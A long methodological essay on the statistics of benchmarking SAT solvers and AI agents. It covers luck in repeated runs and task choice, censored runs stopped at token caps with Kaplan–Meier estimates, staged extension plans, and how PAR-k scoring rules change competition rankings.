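The top three solvers in the application track of the 2014 SAT Competition ran once on each of 300 instances and solved 231, 228 and 226. Hurley and O'Sullivan (2015), in *Statistical Regimes and Runtime Prediction*, ran all three another 100 times on every instance. They varied the runs by renaming the variables and reordering the clauses in each formula, which leaves its logic unchanged. On one instance, the solver SWDiA5BY sometimes finished in three seconds and sometimes ran for the full hour allowed.

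SWDiA5BY officially came second but had the highest average in the reruns, solving 57.1% of instances. The official winner, Lingeling, averaged 55.3%, and Riss BlackBox averaged 53.0%. Hurley and O'Sullivan concluded that the three could have finished in any order. Their reruns support this for the top two places, since Lingeling would still beat SWDiA5BY about one time in nine if the counts follow a bell curve. On the same assumption, Riss BlackBox would beat SWDiA5BY in well under 1% of repeats. The reruns also used different hardware and a shorter timeout than the competition, so luck may not be the only reason the order changed.

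Hurley and O'Sullivan also derived an upper limit on the effect of luck, which an evaluator can calculate without any reruns. If a run solves a task with probability p, the variance of its outcome is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. The share solved in n independent runs therefore has a standard deviation of at most

1/(2√n).

For the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the standard error of the success rate is at most 5.9 percentage points with one run per task. With five runs per task, there are 355 runs and the maximum falls to 2.7 points.

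The actual effect is usually smaller, because p is close to 0 or 1 for many tasks. In the solver reruns, the standard deviation was 0.9 to 1.2 points, compared with a limit of 2.9. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on 500 software tasks, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points, compared with a limit of 2.2. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small coding agent that attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It failed 83 every time and solved 10 every time, so its results varied on only the other 35.

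Agents are not always this consistent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested many agent configurations on four tasks and found that in 42% of the combinations of configuration and task, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. An evaluator who runs each task only once cannot tell whether an agent is consistent.

### Luck in the choice of tasks

Repeating the same tasks does not show how much the result depends on which tasks were chosen. Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023), in *Competitions in AI*, studied this dependence using the published results of the 2016 SAT Competition, whose main track had 29 solvers and 500 instances. Using bootstrap resampling, they drew 500 instances at random with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and recalculated the ranking. They did this 10,000 times.

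The official winner came first in only 38% of the resampled competitions, and 16 different solvers came first at least once. When the researchers tested which differences were statistically significant, 17 solvers tied for first place. Some of the 17 may well be better than others, but the data could not establish a difference. For 164 of the 500 instances, removing just that instance changed the official ranking, and for 36 of them it changed the order of the top three.

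Allen Van Gelder's earlier "careful ranking" (2011) compares solvers in pairs, counts small differences in time as ties, and measures statistical significance. It makes better use of timeouts and ties than a plain count of solved instances. But Hurley and O'Sullivan point out that it still relies on a single run of each solver on each instance.

An evaluator of AI agents can use the bootstrap too, but has to resample whole tasks and keep all the runs of a task together. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models five runs at each of 99 programming problems. Treating each model's 495 runs as independent produced confidence intervals that were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for describing performance on those 99.

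### More tasks or more repeats

Zhou and colleagues separate the two kinds of luck in one formula. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, the variance of the score is

(1/N) × (σ² + w/R),

where σ² is the variance of the success probability between tasks and w is the average of p(1 − p). Repeats shrink only w/R, while extra tasks shrink both terms. On the 99 problems, about 80% of the sets of five runs were all successes or all failures, so w was small. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model.

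For a given number of runs, the average is most accurate when each run uses a different task. *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms* (2019) credits this result to Mauro Birattari, who worked on tuning optimisation algorithms, but adds that single runs give very little information about individual instances. If there are more runs than tasks, the evaluator should spread the runs evenly across the tasks. In experiments on solvers, *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration* (2019) found that an even spread gave smaller errors than picking an instance at random for each run.

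New tasks also cost money to build. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if each task costs a to build and each run costs g, the best number of runs per task is √(w/σ²) × √(a/g). On their problems, √(w/σ²) was about 0.53. If each run cost $10, as in AISI's cyber tests, and each task cost $1,000 to build (an invented figure), the best number would be about five. The value of √(w/σ²) may differ for agents, so an evaluator would have to estimate it from two or three runs per task.

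Repeats are also necessary to measure how reliably a model can do a task. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to do a task only if it succeeded in at least two separate runs, which ruled out single lucky successes. In a dangerous capability evaluation, one success in five runs may still matter, since an attacker can try again.

Not every task needs the same number of repeats. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers an evaluator with 880 coding tasks and enough money for 1,100 runs. The evaluator runs every task once and repeats a random 220, then uses the number of disagreements between the paired runs to estimate how much results vary by chance. This gave narrower confidence intervals than choosing all 1,100 runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

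With more money, an evaluator can concentrate repeats on the tasks with uncertain results. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) first ran every task a few times, then gave more runs to tasks with mixed results. This reduced the variance of the score by 13% to 34% on average, compared with equal repeats. But they tested budgets of 8 to 64 runs per task, which few evaluators could afford for long agent tasks.

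### Shorter runs or fewer tasks

Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Tradeoffs in the Empirical Evaluation of Competing Algorithm Designs*, also measured the trade-off between the number of tasks and the length of runs, using three solvers with dozens of adjustable settings. For each solver, they generated 1,000 designs: the default settings and 999 random combinations. They ran every design on two sets of between 100 and 2,000 instances, capping each run at 5 seconds for easier sets and 300 seconds for harder ones. This produced six large tables of running times.

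From these tables they could work out what a researcher with less computing time would have concluded. They picked the best design using some of the instances and either the full cap, a tenth of it or a hundredth of it. They then scored that design on other instances with the full cap, using a penalised average of running time.

In most of the six cases, using many instances with a low cap worked better. In one case, a researcher with 150 seconds per design did best by running all 50 available instances for 3 seconds each. More than 35% of the instances in that set were not solved by any design even in 300 seconds, so running them for longer used a lot of time without helping to tell the designs apart. Designs that solved many instances quickly also tended to do well with more time.

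In one exception, with 100 seconds per design, 20 instances at 5 seconds each gave better results than 200 at half a second. The best design took almost a second on average, so the half-second cap probably stopped many of its runs.

Hutter and colleagues then reanalysed the ten finalists of the 2007 SAT Competition, which had run on 234 industrial instances with a cap of 5,000 seconds, this time to find the full ranking. They counted how often a comparison between two solvers gave a different result from the same comparison on other instances with the full cap. Ranking all ten accurately required long cutoffs, although about 300 seconds was enough to identify one very good solver. With only a tenth of the computing time, the organisers would have done better to shorten the runs than to drop instances.

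The number of tasks an evaluator can safely drop also varies between task sets. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed the results of three sets of agent tasks to see how many tasks were needed to decide which of two agents was better. Huang allowed at most 5% of decisions to be wrong in either direction and at most a quarter of the comparisons to remain undecided. Within these limits, AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, needed 15% of its tasks, while SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, needed 90%.

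### Why a danger level needs long runs

Shorter runs can still rank models correctly if the better models are also ahead early on. But a danger evaluation has to estimate a model's level of capability, and if short runs make that estimate too low, adding tasks cannot correct it. Dropping tasks at random makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

Suppose a model would solve 60% of tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens and 45% with a cap of 5 million. An evaluator has a tenth of the compute needed to run every task at the higher cap, and for simplicity we assume that compute use is proportional to the cap. The table gives the expected score and its approximate standard deviation, with one run per task.

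| Tasks in the full set | All tasks, cap of 5 million | A tenth of the tasks, cap of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% ± 2 | 60% ± 7 |
| 71 | 45% ± 6 | 60% ± 18 |

If the danger threshold is 50%, the short runs on 500 tasks would lead the evaluator to the wrong conclusion with high statistical confidence. The long runs on 50 tasks would typically give a 95% interval from about 46% to 74%, which includes the right answer but is too wide to show whether the success rate is above the threshold. With 71 tasks, neither plan works well. Seven long runs are too few to support a conclusion, and their typical error would be about as large as that of the short runs.

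The advice of Hutter and colleagues still applies to a level if the success curve is flat beyond the lower cap, as it was for HealthBench, but the evaluator needs some long runs to find that out. Cheng and colleagues proved a related limit for evaluations in which each run is a series of attempts that ends at the first success. If successes may come only at the last attempt, unfinished runs provide no information about the final result, so the number of full-length runs limits how small an error any method can guarantee. Cheng and colleagues measured the budget in attempts, but the same reasoning applies to tokens within one long attempt.

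The evaluator also has to choose the tasks for long runs at random. Agents often solve the cheapest tasks early, so starting with those to save money would produce a sample with few late successes.

### A staged plan

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by giving every task a short run and then extending a random sample of the unfinished runs. Suppose the evaluator first runs each of 200 tasks once, pausing any run that reaches 5 million tokens and saving its state. If 90 runs succeed before that limit, after an average of 2 million tokens, and the other 110 are unfinished, this stage uses 90 × 2 + 110 × 5 = 730 million tokens.

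In the second stage, the evaluator picks 30 of the 110 unfinished runs at random and resumes them with a cap of 50 million tokens. Nine succeed. Each of the 30 runs stands for 110/30, or about 3.7, of the unfinished runs, so the estimated score at 50 million tokens is

(90 + 110 × 9/30) / 200 = 61.5%.

Adding the nine successes to the first 90 without this weighting would give 49.5%, because the 80 runs that the evaluator never resumed would count as failures.

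If the nine late successes need an average of 20 million more tokens and the other 21 runs use all 45 million, the second stage will take 1.125 billion tokens. This brings the total to about 1.9 billion, compared with about 4.9 billion for resuming all 110 runs. But resuming only 30 of them adds a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Resuming 60 would reduce this to about 2 points and use another 1.1 billion tokens. Random variation between runs would remain in either case, with a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points for 200 runs.

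The agent should not know about the pause at 5 million tokens. Any run that ended by itself in the first stage keeps its result and doesn't enter the draw.

The calculation changes if the evaluator cannot save and resume runs. A new long run gives the model a second attempt at an unsolved task, so adding the new successes to the 90 early ones would overstate what a single run achieves. The evaluator should therefore also rerun some of the solved tasks and base the estimate only on the long runs. If the long runs succeed on 9 of 10 solved tasks and 12 of 30 unsolved tasks, the estimate is 0.45 × 90% + 0.55 × 40% = 62.5%. Counting every solved task as a certain success would give 67%.

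The sample can give some runs a higher chance of selection than others. An evaluator might resume half of the runs that seem to be making progress and a fifth of the others, then count each resumed run from the first group twice and each from the second five times. But the evaluator must set these chances before drawing the sample and wait for every selected run to finish. Shen and colleagues warn that replacing slow runs with ones that finish sooner can bias the score. With long agent runs, the first to finish would mostly be successes, so the estimate would be too high.

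A small sample can also miss every late success. If none of the 30 resumed runs had succeeded, as many as 8 of the original 110 could have been late successes at 95% confidence, which would add 4 points to the score.

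## Separate runs stopped by the cap from runs that failed

An unsolved run may have ended in a wrong answer, or the evaluator may have stopped it at the cap while it could still have succeeded. Runs stopped this way are called censored, and they are the only unsolved runs whose result more tokens might have changed. An evaluator who records how each run ended can work out how much higher the score could have been without the cap.

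### Time limits in studies of learning programs

Around 1990, researchers were testing whether programs could solve problems faster by learning from their earlier solutions, a method called explanation-based learning (EBL). Segre, Elkan and Russell (1991) used an invented example in *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL* to show that the time limit could reverse the result of such a test. In the example, two versions of a program, one with learning and one without, attempt the same five problems. The table gives the total time each version uses, including time spent on problems it doesn't solve.

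| Limit per problem | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.50 seconds | 2.98 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 3.00 seconds | 3.48 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 4.50 seconds | 3.61 seconds |
| 6 seconds or more | 7.50 seconds | 3.61 seconds |

With a limit of 1 second, learning seems to slow the program down by 19%. With a limit of at least 6 seconds, the program solves everything with or without learning, and learning cuts the total time by about half.

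Leaving out the unsolved problems makes the comparison worse. On the problems that both versions solve within 3 seconds, the learning version is 69% slower. This comparison excludes the fifth problem, which takes 6 seconds without learning and is where the learning version has its main advantage.

In *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments*, Etzioni and Etzioni (1994) compared censored runs to patients still alive when a five-year clinical trial ends. They pointed out that if each program has at least one censored run, no test can compare the programs' average times without assumptions about how running times are distributed, because a censored run could have taken any amount of time beyond the limit.

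They therefore tested which program was faster on more problems. If one program solves a problem and the other reaches the limit, the first was faster, however long the other would have taken. If both reach the limit, the test counts that problem against the program that the researcher expects to be faster. A significant result would therefore remain significant with any higher limit. The test is inconclusive if the program expected to be faster reaches the limit on too many problems. At the 1% significance level, it can do so on at most about 40% of the sample.

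This test ignores the size of the differences. On about 100 scheduling problems, learned rules cut a program's total time from 4,391 seconds to 685, but the program was faster with the rules on 48 problems and slower on 41, so the test found no significant difference. A second test, which also ranks the differences by size, found a significant difference, but it can handle only about half as many censored runs. *A Bootstrap Test for Comparing Performance of Programs When Data Are Censored* (Cohen and Kim, 1993) proposed an alternative that Etzioni and Etzioni describe as more sensitive.

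Some comparisons depend less on the limit. Hutter and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Simon and Chatalic in which comparisons between SAT solvers were fairly stable across three limits.

### How agent runs end

The programs in these studies either solved a problem or ran out of time. Agent runs can also end in other ways, and only some endings count as censoring.

| How the run ended | Could this run have succeeded with a higher cap? | How to count it |
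|---|---|---|
| Success | It already has | Success, at the number of tokens used |
| Final wrong answer | No | Failure |
| Agent gave up | No | Failure |
| Refusal | No | Failure, reported separately |
| Crash | No, but it might have without the fault | Rerun, or censored if the fault was unrelated to the agent's progress |
| Cap | Yes | Censored |

A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task, so the evaluator should report refusals separately. Evaluators can usually rerun attempts that crashed. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, repeated every run in which a single call to the model took longer than 90 minutes. Rerunning can bias the results if the agent caused the fault, for instance by using up the machine's memory on the hardest tasks.

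Statisticians call a final wrong answer a competing event, because the run can no longer succeed after it. Treating it as censored overstates the agent's success rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, each capped at 10 million tokens. In 40 of them, it submits a final wrong answer after 1 million tokens. Of the other 60, 30 succeed at 5 million and 30 reach the cap. The agent succeeded in 30% of its runs, but if the evaluator treats the wrong answers as censored, the estimate becomes 30 out of 60, or 50%. That would be the success rate if the 40 runs had continued and done as well as the rest, but the agent had already ended them.

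Whether a capped run counts as censored also depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) counted the 23 of its 1,080 runs that ended at a limit of 98,304 output tokens as ordinary results under a fixed budget. This is correct if the aim is to measure what an agent can do within that budget, such as how much help a user with little money could get. The 23 runs are censored if the aim is to estimate what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

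### Bounds on the score without a cap

Let s be the share of runs that succeeded and c the share that reached the cap without succeeding. If the capped runs had continued with a larger budget, somewhere between none and all of them would have succeeded, so the success rate would have been between

s and s + c.

These bounds need no assumption about the shape of the success curve. The table applies them to the runs in which McFadyen and colleagues told agents whether each submission was right. In the last column, runs that ended because of repeated answers count as failures.

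| Benchmark | Solved | Stopped for repeating an answer | Reached the cap | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 65.8–79.0% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 64.7–69.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 49.5–53.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 68.7–69.0% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, continuing the capped runs could have added at most 0.3 points, because almost every unsolved run had ended for another reason. On Terminal-Bench, it could have added up to 13.2 points, and scores were still rising at the cap, so the lower bound is probably too low. HealthBench is not in the table because a run counted as solved only with a perfect score, which no run achieved.

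The calculation works only if c excludes runs that had already succeeded. When McFadyen and colleagues did not tell agents whether their answers were right, agents kept working after solving a task, and 34.5% of Terminal-Bench runs reached the cap. Some of these runs had already produced a correct answer, so adding 34.5% to the solved share would count them twice.

The bounds describe what would have happened if the same runs had continued under the same rules. They don't account for chance in the choice of tasks or in the runs themselves. Since they average over six models, the range for any one model could be wider or narrower. A better scaffold or a fresh attempt at a failed task could raise success above the upper bound.

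### Runs stopped for repeating an answer

Runs that ended because of repeated answers are harder to classify. In most of the tests, if an agent submitted at least three answers in a row without running any commands in between, a separate model judged whether the answers were essentially the same. If they were, the software ended the run.

The evaluator's rule stopped these runs because they seemed to be stuck. In the runs with feedback, the agent kept submitting the same answer after learning it was wrong. These runs could be called censored, since they still had tokens left, but they were probably less likely to succeed than runs still trying new ideas. The judging model can also make mistakes, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that it may be stricter on some benchmarks than on others.

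If the runs stopped by the rule count as censored, the upper bound is about 100% on all four benchmarks, and the bounds are almost uninformative. An evaluator can narrow the range by turning the rule off and resuming a random sample of these runs. Suppose 50 of them on Terminal-Bench continued to the cap and none succeeded. At 95% confidence, at most 5.8% of all the runs stopped by the rule would have succeeded, adding at most 1.2 points to the score. The upper bound would then be about 80%, allowing for both these runs and the capped ones.

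### Combining runs with different caps

If some runs had a higher cap than others, the evaluator can calculate an estimate instead of only bounds. Kaplan and Meier's 1958 method combines the runs by calculating, at each time a success occurred, the share of runs still in progress that succeeded then.

Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs. Five have a cap of 10 million tokens, and two of them succeed, at 2 and 6 million. The other five have a cap of 50 million, and three of them succeed, at 4, 20 and 40 million. The five runs that don't succeed all reach their caps.

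| Tokens used | Runs in progress | Successes | Share unsolved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 4 million | 9 | 1 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 6 million | 8 | 1 | 80% × 7/8 = 70% |
| 20 million | 4 | 1 | 70% × 3/4 = 52.5% |
| 40 million | 3 | 1 | 52.5% × 2/3 = 35% |

Three runs leave the calculation at 10 million tokens, so only four are in progress at 20 million. The estimated success rate at 50 million tokens is 100% − 35% = 65%. Dividing the five successes by the ten runs would give 50%, but that treats the three runs that stopped at 10 million as if they had failed at 50 million.

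In general, if n<sub>j</sub> runs are in progress just before the budget t<sub>j</sub> and d<sub>j</sub> of them succeed there, the estimate is

F(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − d<sub>j</sub>/n<sub>j</sub>),

where the product covers every t<sub>j</sub> up to t. The staged plan in the previous section uses the same calculation. There, 55% of runs were unfinished after the first stage and 21 of the 30 resumed runs stayed unsolved, so the estimate was 1 − 0.55 × 21/30 = 61.5%.

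The estimate becomes less certain as fewer runs remain. In the ten-run example, its standard error at 50 million tokens is about 19 percentage points, mostly because few runs went past 10 million.

When a run ends in a wrong answer, the evaluator should keep counting it as in progress until the cap it would have reached. This treats the run as one that will never succeed. Removing it when it ends would treat it as censored and overstate success, as in the example with 100 runs.

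If every run has the same cap, the Kaplan–Meier method gives the same result as a simple count, because no run leaves the calculation before the cap. After three successes in ten runs, for example, the unsolved share is 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 7/10. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) plots Kaplan–Meier curves for agents that all had a limit of 20 steps. The curves show when agents ended their runs, but their values match simple counts, and they don't show what would happen after step 20.

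The method is more useful when evaluators extend only some of their runs. In AISI's simulated network attack, only some of Sonnet 4.5's runs went beyond 10 million tokens. An evaluator could still use all the runs to estimate how often the model reaches a given step, provided the choice of which runs to extend did not depend on how well they were going.

### Why the reason for stopping matters

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the stopped runs would have done as well from then on as the runs that continued. That is reasonable if the evaluator assigned the caps at random before the runs began, but not if they watched the runs and stopped the ones that looked hopeless.

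Suppose all ten runs in the example had a cap of 50 million tokens, but the evaluator stopped three at 10 million because they seemed stuck. The true success rate is 50% if none of the three would have succeeded and 80% if all three would have, so the estimate of 65% could be too high or too low. The data are the same in both cases, so the evaluator can't tell which is right without knowing why the runs stopped.

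Caps that depend on the task cause a similar problem. If easy tasks have a cap of 10 million tokens and hard ones 50 million, only runs on hard tasks continue past 10 million. The estimate then treats the unfinished easy tasks as equally hard, so it is probably too low.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the condition for a related problem, estimating how many responses a model gives before an unsafe one. The researcher may set a different limit for each prompt, based on the prompt's content, but must not change the limit in reaction to the model's responses. The analysis then has to account for the differences between prompts. For agents, this means choosing each cap before the run starts and recording how it was chosen.

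### Beyond the highest cap

None of these methods can show what would happen beyond the highest cap. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) gives an extreme example. Algorithm A solves 99 of 100 problems in one second each but runs for ten days on the last without solving it. Algorithm B runs for ten days on every problem and solves none. Most people would prefer A, but B could have the lower average running time. If B needs just over ten days per problem and A needs 100 years for its last one, B averages about ten days and A about one year. If neither algorithm ever finishes its unsolved problems, both averages are infinite.

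An evaluator can fit a formula to the observed part of a success curve and extend it, but formulas that fit equally well can give very different predictions. The table compares two invented cases with a cap of 10 million tokens. In the first, every task is solvable and the hazard varies between tasks, as in the earlier Gamma calculation, with a = 0.75 and b = 8.2 million tokens. In the second, the model can never solve 40% of the tasks, and on the rest it has a constant hazard equal to a 50% chance of success in every 5 million tokens.

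| Budget in tokens | Every task solvable | 40% never solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 18% | 18% |
| 5 million | 30% | 30% |
| 7.5 million | 39% | 39% |
| 10 million (the cap) | 45% | 45% |
| 50 million | 77% | 60% |
| 100 million | 86% | 60% |
| 1 billion | 97% | 60% |

Below the cap, the two curves differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, which is too small a difference to detect with a few hundred runs. At 100 million tokens, they differ by 26 points. If the danger threshold were 70%, only one of the two formulas would predict that the model reaches it.

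An evaluator can't assume that every task will eventually be solved. For example, in one set of 767 SAT instances that Tornede, Wever and colleagues used, 229 were not solved by any of 31 solvers within the 20-minute limit. Some of these might have taken 21 minutes and others many years. A reference solution shows that a task is possible, but not that a particular model would find one.

An evaluator who extrapolates should therefore fit several formulas, including one in which some tasks are never solved, and report the range of predictions. Running even a small random sample of tasks at a higher cap would give stronger evidence. In the example, the two cases differ by 17 points at 50 million tokens, so about 130 runs at that cap would usually distinguish them.

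### Predictions within the cap

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with censored times, can still use capped runs well if the predictions stay within the cap. *Run2Survive* (Tornede, Wever and colleagues, 2020) used it to predict which solver would work best on a new problem, and tested the approach on 26 collections of solver results. The share of runs that had reached the time limit ranged from 7% to 73.5% across the collections.

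Earlier methods dropped the runs stopped by the limit or replaced their unknown times with a fixed value, such as the limit itself or ten times the limit. Dropping them removes the slowest runs and makes solvers look too fast. Using the limit also underestimates the true times. Another method estimates each missing time from a bell curve, but researchers have found that solver running times have heavy tails. In tests by Tornede and colleagues, this method did not improve the typical result of the prediction method they applied it to.

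Their own method groups similar problems and estimates each solver's hazard within a group from the number of successes among runs still in progress. A censored run counts as in progress until it stops, as in the Kaplan–Meier calculation. The researchers then choose a solver using the whole predicted distribution of running times, because a solver with a shorter expected time can also be more likely to reach the limit. A version that gave extra weight to long running times did better than the best single solver in 25 of the 26 collections, more than any earlier method did. But the researchers tested only problems that at least one solver had solved, so the results don't show how well the method would predict success on the others.

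Davidov and colleagues used censored data to calculate a lower bound, rather than a best estimate, for the number of responses a model would produce to a new prompt before its first unsafe one. The bound was meant to hold for 90% of prompts. Unsafe responses can be as rare as one in a million, so many prompts produce none within any practical number of samples.

They first trained a model to predict when an unsafe response would appear, then used a separate set of prompts to correct its predictions. For each of these prompts, they decided at random whether to sample responses up to a limit based on the prediction or skip the prompt. A prompt with a one-in-four chance of selection counted four times if selected, to represent similar prompts that were skipped. They then chose the highest bounds for which an unsafe response appeared before the bound on an estimated 10% of prompts or fewer.

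In a test with a small language model and about 30 million responses, these bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every sampling budget. The researchers could check up to 2,400 responses per test prompt. Two simpler methods sometimes predicted more than that, so the researchers could report only a range for the share of prompts on which those methods' bounds held. An automatic classifier labeled responses as safe or unsafe, and its errors would affect all of these results.

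An evaluator could use the same approach to estimate the fewest tokens an agent would need on most tasks, but it requires far more tasks than most agent evaluations have. Davidov and colleagues proved a guarantee that falls short of 90% by a margin that shrinks as the number of prompts grows. With about 20,000 prompts, as in their test, the margin is at least 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. With the 71 tasks in AISI's hacking set, it would be at least 54 points, so the guarantee would cover at most 36% of tasks. The guarantee also applies to the average over all prompts of the same kind, so it may not hold for a subgroup, such as the prompts that look safest.

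## Choose a score that fits the question

An evaluator who knows how and when each run ended still has to combine the results into a score. The simplest score is the share of tasks solved within the cap, which gives no credit for speed. Solver competitions have tried several ways of rewarding speed, and the choice of rule has sometimes determined which solver won.

### Penalised average running time

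The penalised average running time, or PAR-k, counts each solved task at its running time and each unsolved task at k times the cap. If a solver solves S of N tasks, the running times of the solved tasks add up to τ, and the cap is c, then

PAR-k = (τ + k·c·(N − S)) / N.

Lower scores are better. Setting k to 1 gives the capped mean, which treats a run stopped at the cap as if it had succeeded at that moment. The SAT Competition uses PAR-2, which counts each unsolved task as twice the cap, while PAR-10 counts it as ten times the cap. Heule, Järvisalo and Suda (2019) point out in *SAT Race 2019* that ranking by the number of solved tasks is the limit of PAR-k as k grows, because the penalties eventually outweigh any difference in speed.

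Suppose two solvers attempt 100 tasks with a cap of 100 units of time per task. Solver A solves 60 tasks in 10 units each, and solver B solves 70 in 60 units each.

| Score | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped mean (k = 1) | 46 | 72 | A |
| PAR-2 | 86 | 102 | A |
| PAR-10 | 406 | 342 | B |
| Tasks solved | 60 | 70 | B |

For any k, A scores 6 + 40k and B scores 42 + 30k, so their order changes at k = 3.6. The order also depends on the cap. With a cap of 50, B solves nothing, and A wins on all four scores.

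### How the SAT Competition changed its rule

In the mid-2000s, the SAT Competition awarded points from "purses". According to its *Overview of the competition*, the organisers divided each purse among the solvers that had earned it, and there were separate purses for solving instances, for speed and for series of related instances.

When the organisers of the 2009 SAT Competition reconsidered this rule, they reported criticisms that it mixed different goals in one number and that the order of two solvers could depend on a third. Suppose each instance has a purse of 1,000 points. If only A solves one instance and only B solves two others, B leads by 2,000 points to 1,000. If two more solvers enter and solve the same two instances as B, B's total drops to 667 and A takes the lead. In one category of the 2007 competition, the solver TTS had the highest purse score with 37 solved instances,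 although minisat had solved 71.

The organisers asked competitors to vote on a replacement. One option was to count solved instances and use total time to break ties, so that speed could never make up for an unsolved instance. Other options added up running times, or their logarithms, with a penalty for each failure. The organisers thought that whether speed should compensate for a failure probably depended on what the user needed.

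They also recalculated the 2007 results under several of these rules. In the category that TTS had led, a version of SATzilla that solved 69 instances beat minisat on the logarithmic score when the penalty factor was 10, 100 or 1,000, but lost to it when the factor was 10,000.

The competition then used the count for several years. The organisers ranked at least one 2009 track this way (SAT Competition, *SAT 2009 Competition*, 2009), and *Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition* (Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel, 2011) adopted the same rule for the main track. *SAT Competition 2016* (Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo, 2017) reports that the top three solvers in the 2016 main track solved 203, 202 and 201 instances, and that a slightly different timeout could have changed their order.

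By 2018, the organisers had switched to PAR-2 (Heule, Järvisalo and Suda, 2019, *SAT Competition 2018*). According to Codel and colleagues, they did so because it favours faster solvers instead of only counting solved instances. The SAT Competition still used PAR-2 in every track in 2026. Other competitions kept counting solved instances, including the 2024 contest for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which handle a related kind of logical problem. CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, publishes the contest's results.

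PAR-2 has several times ranked a solver above one that solved more instances. In 2019, the winner of one track had solved 241 instances and the runner-up 244. In the 2020 main track, Froleyks and colleagues report that CMS-ccnr-lsids took third place with 248 solved instances, ahead of CaDiCaL-alluip-trail with 250. Their published scores imply that CMS-ccnr-lsids took about 750 seconds per solved instance and CaDiCaL-alluip-trail about 1,085. CaDiCaL-alluip-trail would have ranked higher if each unsolved instance had counted as more than about 8.5 times the time limit, instead of twice.

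### What the penalty implies

Graham and colleagues consider k an arbitrary choice, and they object more strongly to the capped mean. Suppose a user pays one dollar per unit of computing time and gains v dollars from a solution. A run that succeeds at time t earns v − t dollars, and a run that reaches the cap c loses c dollars. Choosing the solver with the lowest capped mean is the same as maximising average profit with v = 0, which treats a solution as worth nothing.

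The choice of k in PAR-k implies a value for each solution. A success scores t and a failure scores k·c, with lower scores being better. Subtracting (k − 1)·c from both changes every solver's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. With the sign reversed, a success then scores (k − 1)·c − t and a failure scores −c, which is the user's profit when v = (k − 1)·c. PAR-2 therefore values a solution at c, the full time cap, and PAR-10 values it at 9c. In the example, B is the better choice only if a solution is worth more than 260 units of computing time.

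Because this implied value depends on the cap, PAR-k scores from different caps are not comparable. As Graham and colleagues point out, a solver's score can even improve when the cap rises and everything else stays the same. With a cap of 59, solver B solves nothing and its PAR-2 score is 118. With a cap of 61, it solves 70 tasks and its score falls to 78.6, even though its runs take longer in total. In general, PAR-k falls as the cap rises if the hazard at the cap is above

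k / ((k − 1)·c).

Raising the cap by 1% lowers the PAR-2 score if an unfinished run has more than about a 2% chance of succeeding in the added time. The capped mean can never fall when the cap rises.

Cutting the parallel track's timeout from 5,000 to 1,000 seconds in 2025 greatly changed the scores. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers at Amazon Web Services, which ran the track, had asked for the cut. The old timeout was too long for most of their users' applications, and the shorter one left the results mostly unchanged. But the winning PAR-2 score fell from 1,398 to 395, even though the winner solved fewer instances than the year before (337 of 400, compared with 353). Most of the drop came from the smaller penalty, since an unsolved instance now added 2,000 seconds instead of 10,000.

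### Scoring when the cap is unknown

Graham and colleagues propose choosing a score by first stating what the user wants. They begin with six axioms about a user's preferences between algorithms:

- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Monotonicity:** a user who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery that gives A a higher chance of being the one that runs.
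- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** replacing each possible running time with an equally good lottery leaves the algorithm's overall value unchanged.
- **Eagerness:** finishing sooner is never worse.
- **Relevance:** solving the problem before the cap is better than not solving it.

The first four closely follow the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The last two are specific to running times.

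Graham and colleagues proved that a user who accepts these axioms must rank algorithms by an average utility. The utility u(t, cap) is the value of solving a problem at time t under a given time cap. It is 1 for an immediate solution, never increases with t, and is 0 once t reaches the cap. To find a value in between, one can ask the user to compare a solution at time t with a gamble that gives either an immediate solution or none. If the user finds the two equally good when the chance of an immediate solution is 70%, the utility is 0.7.

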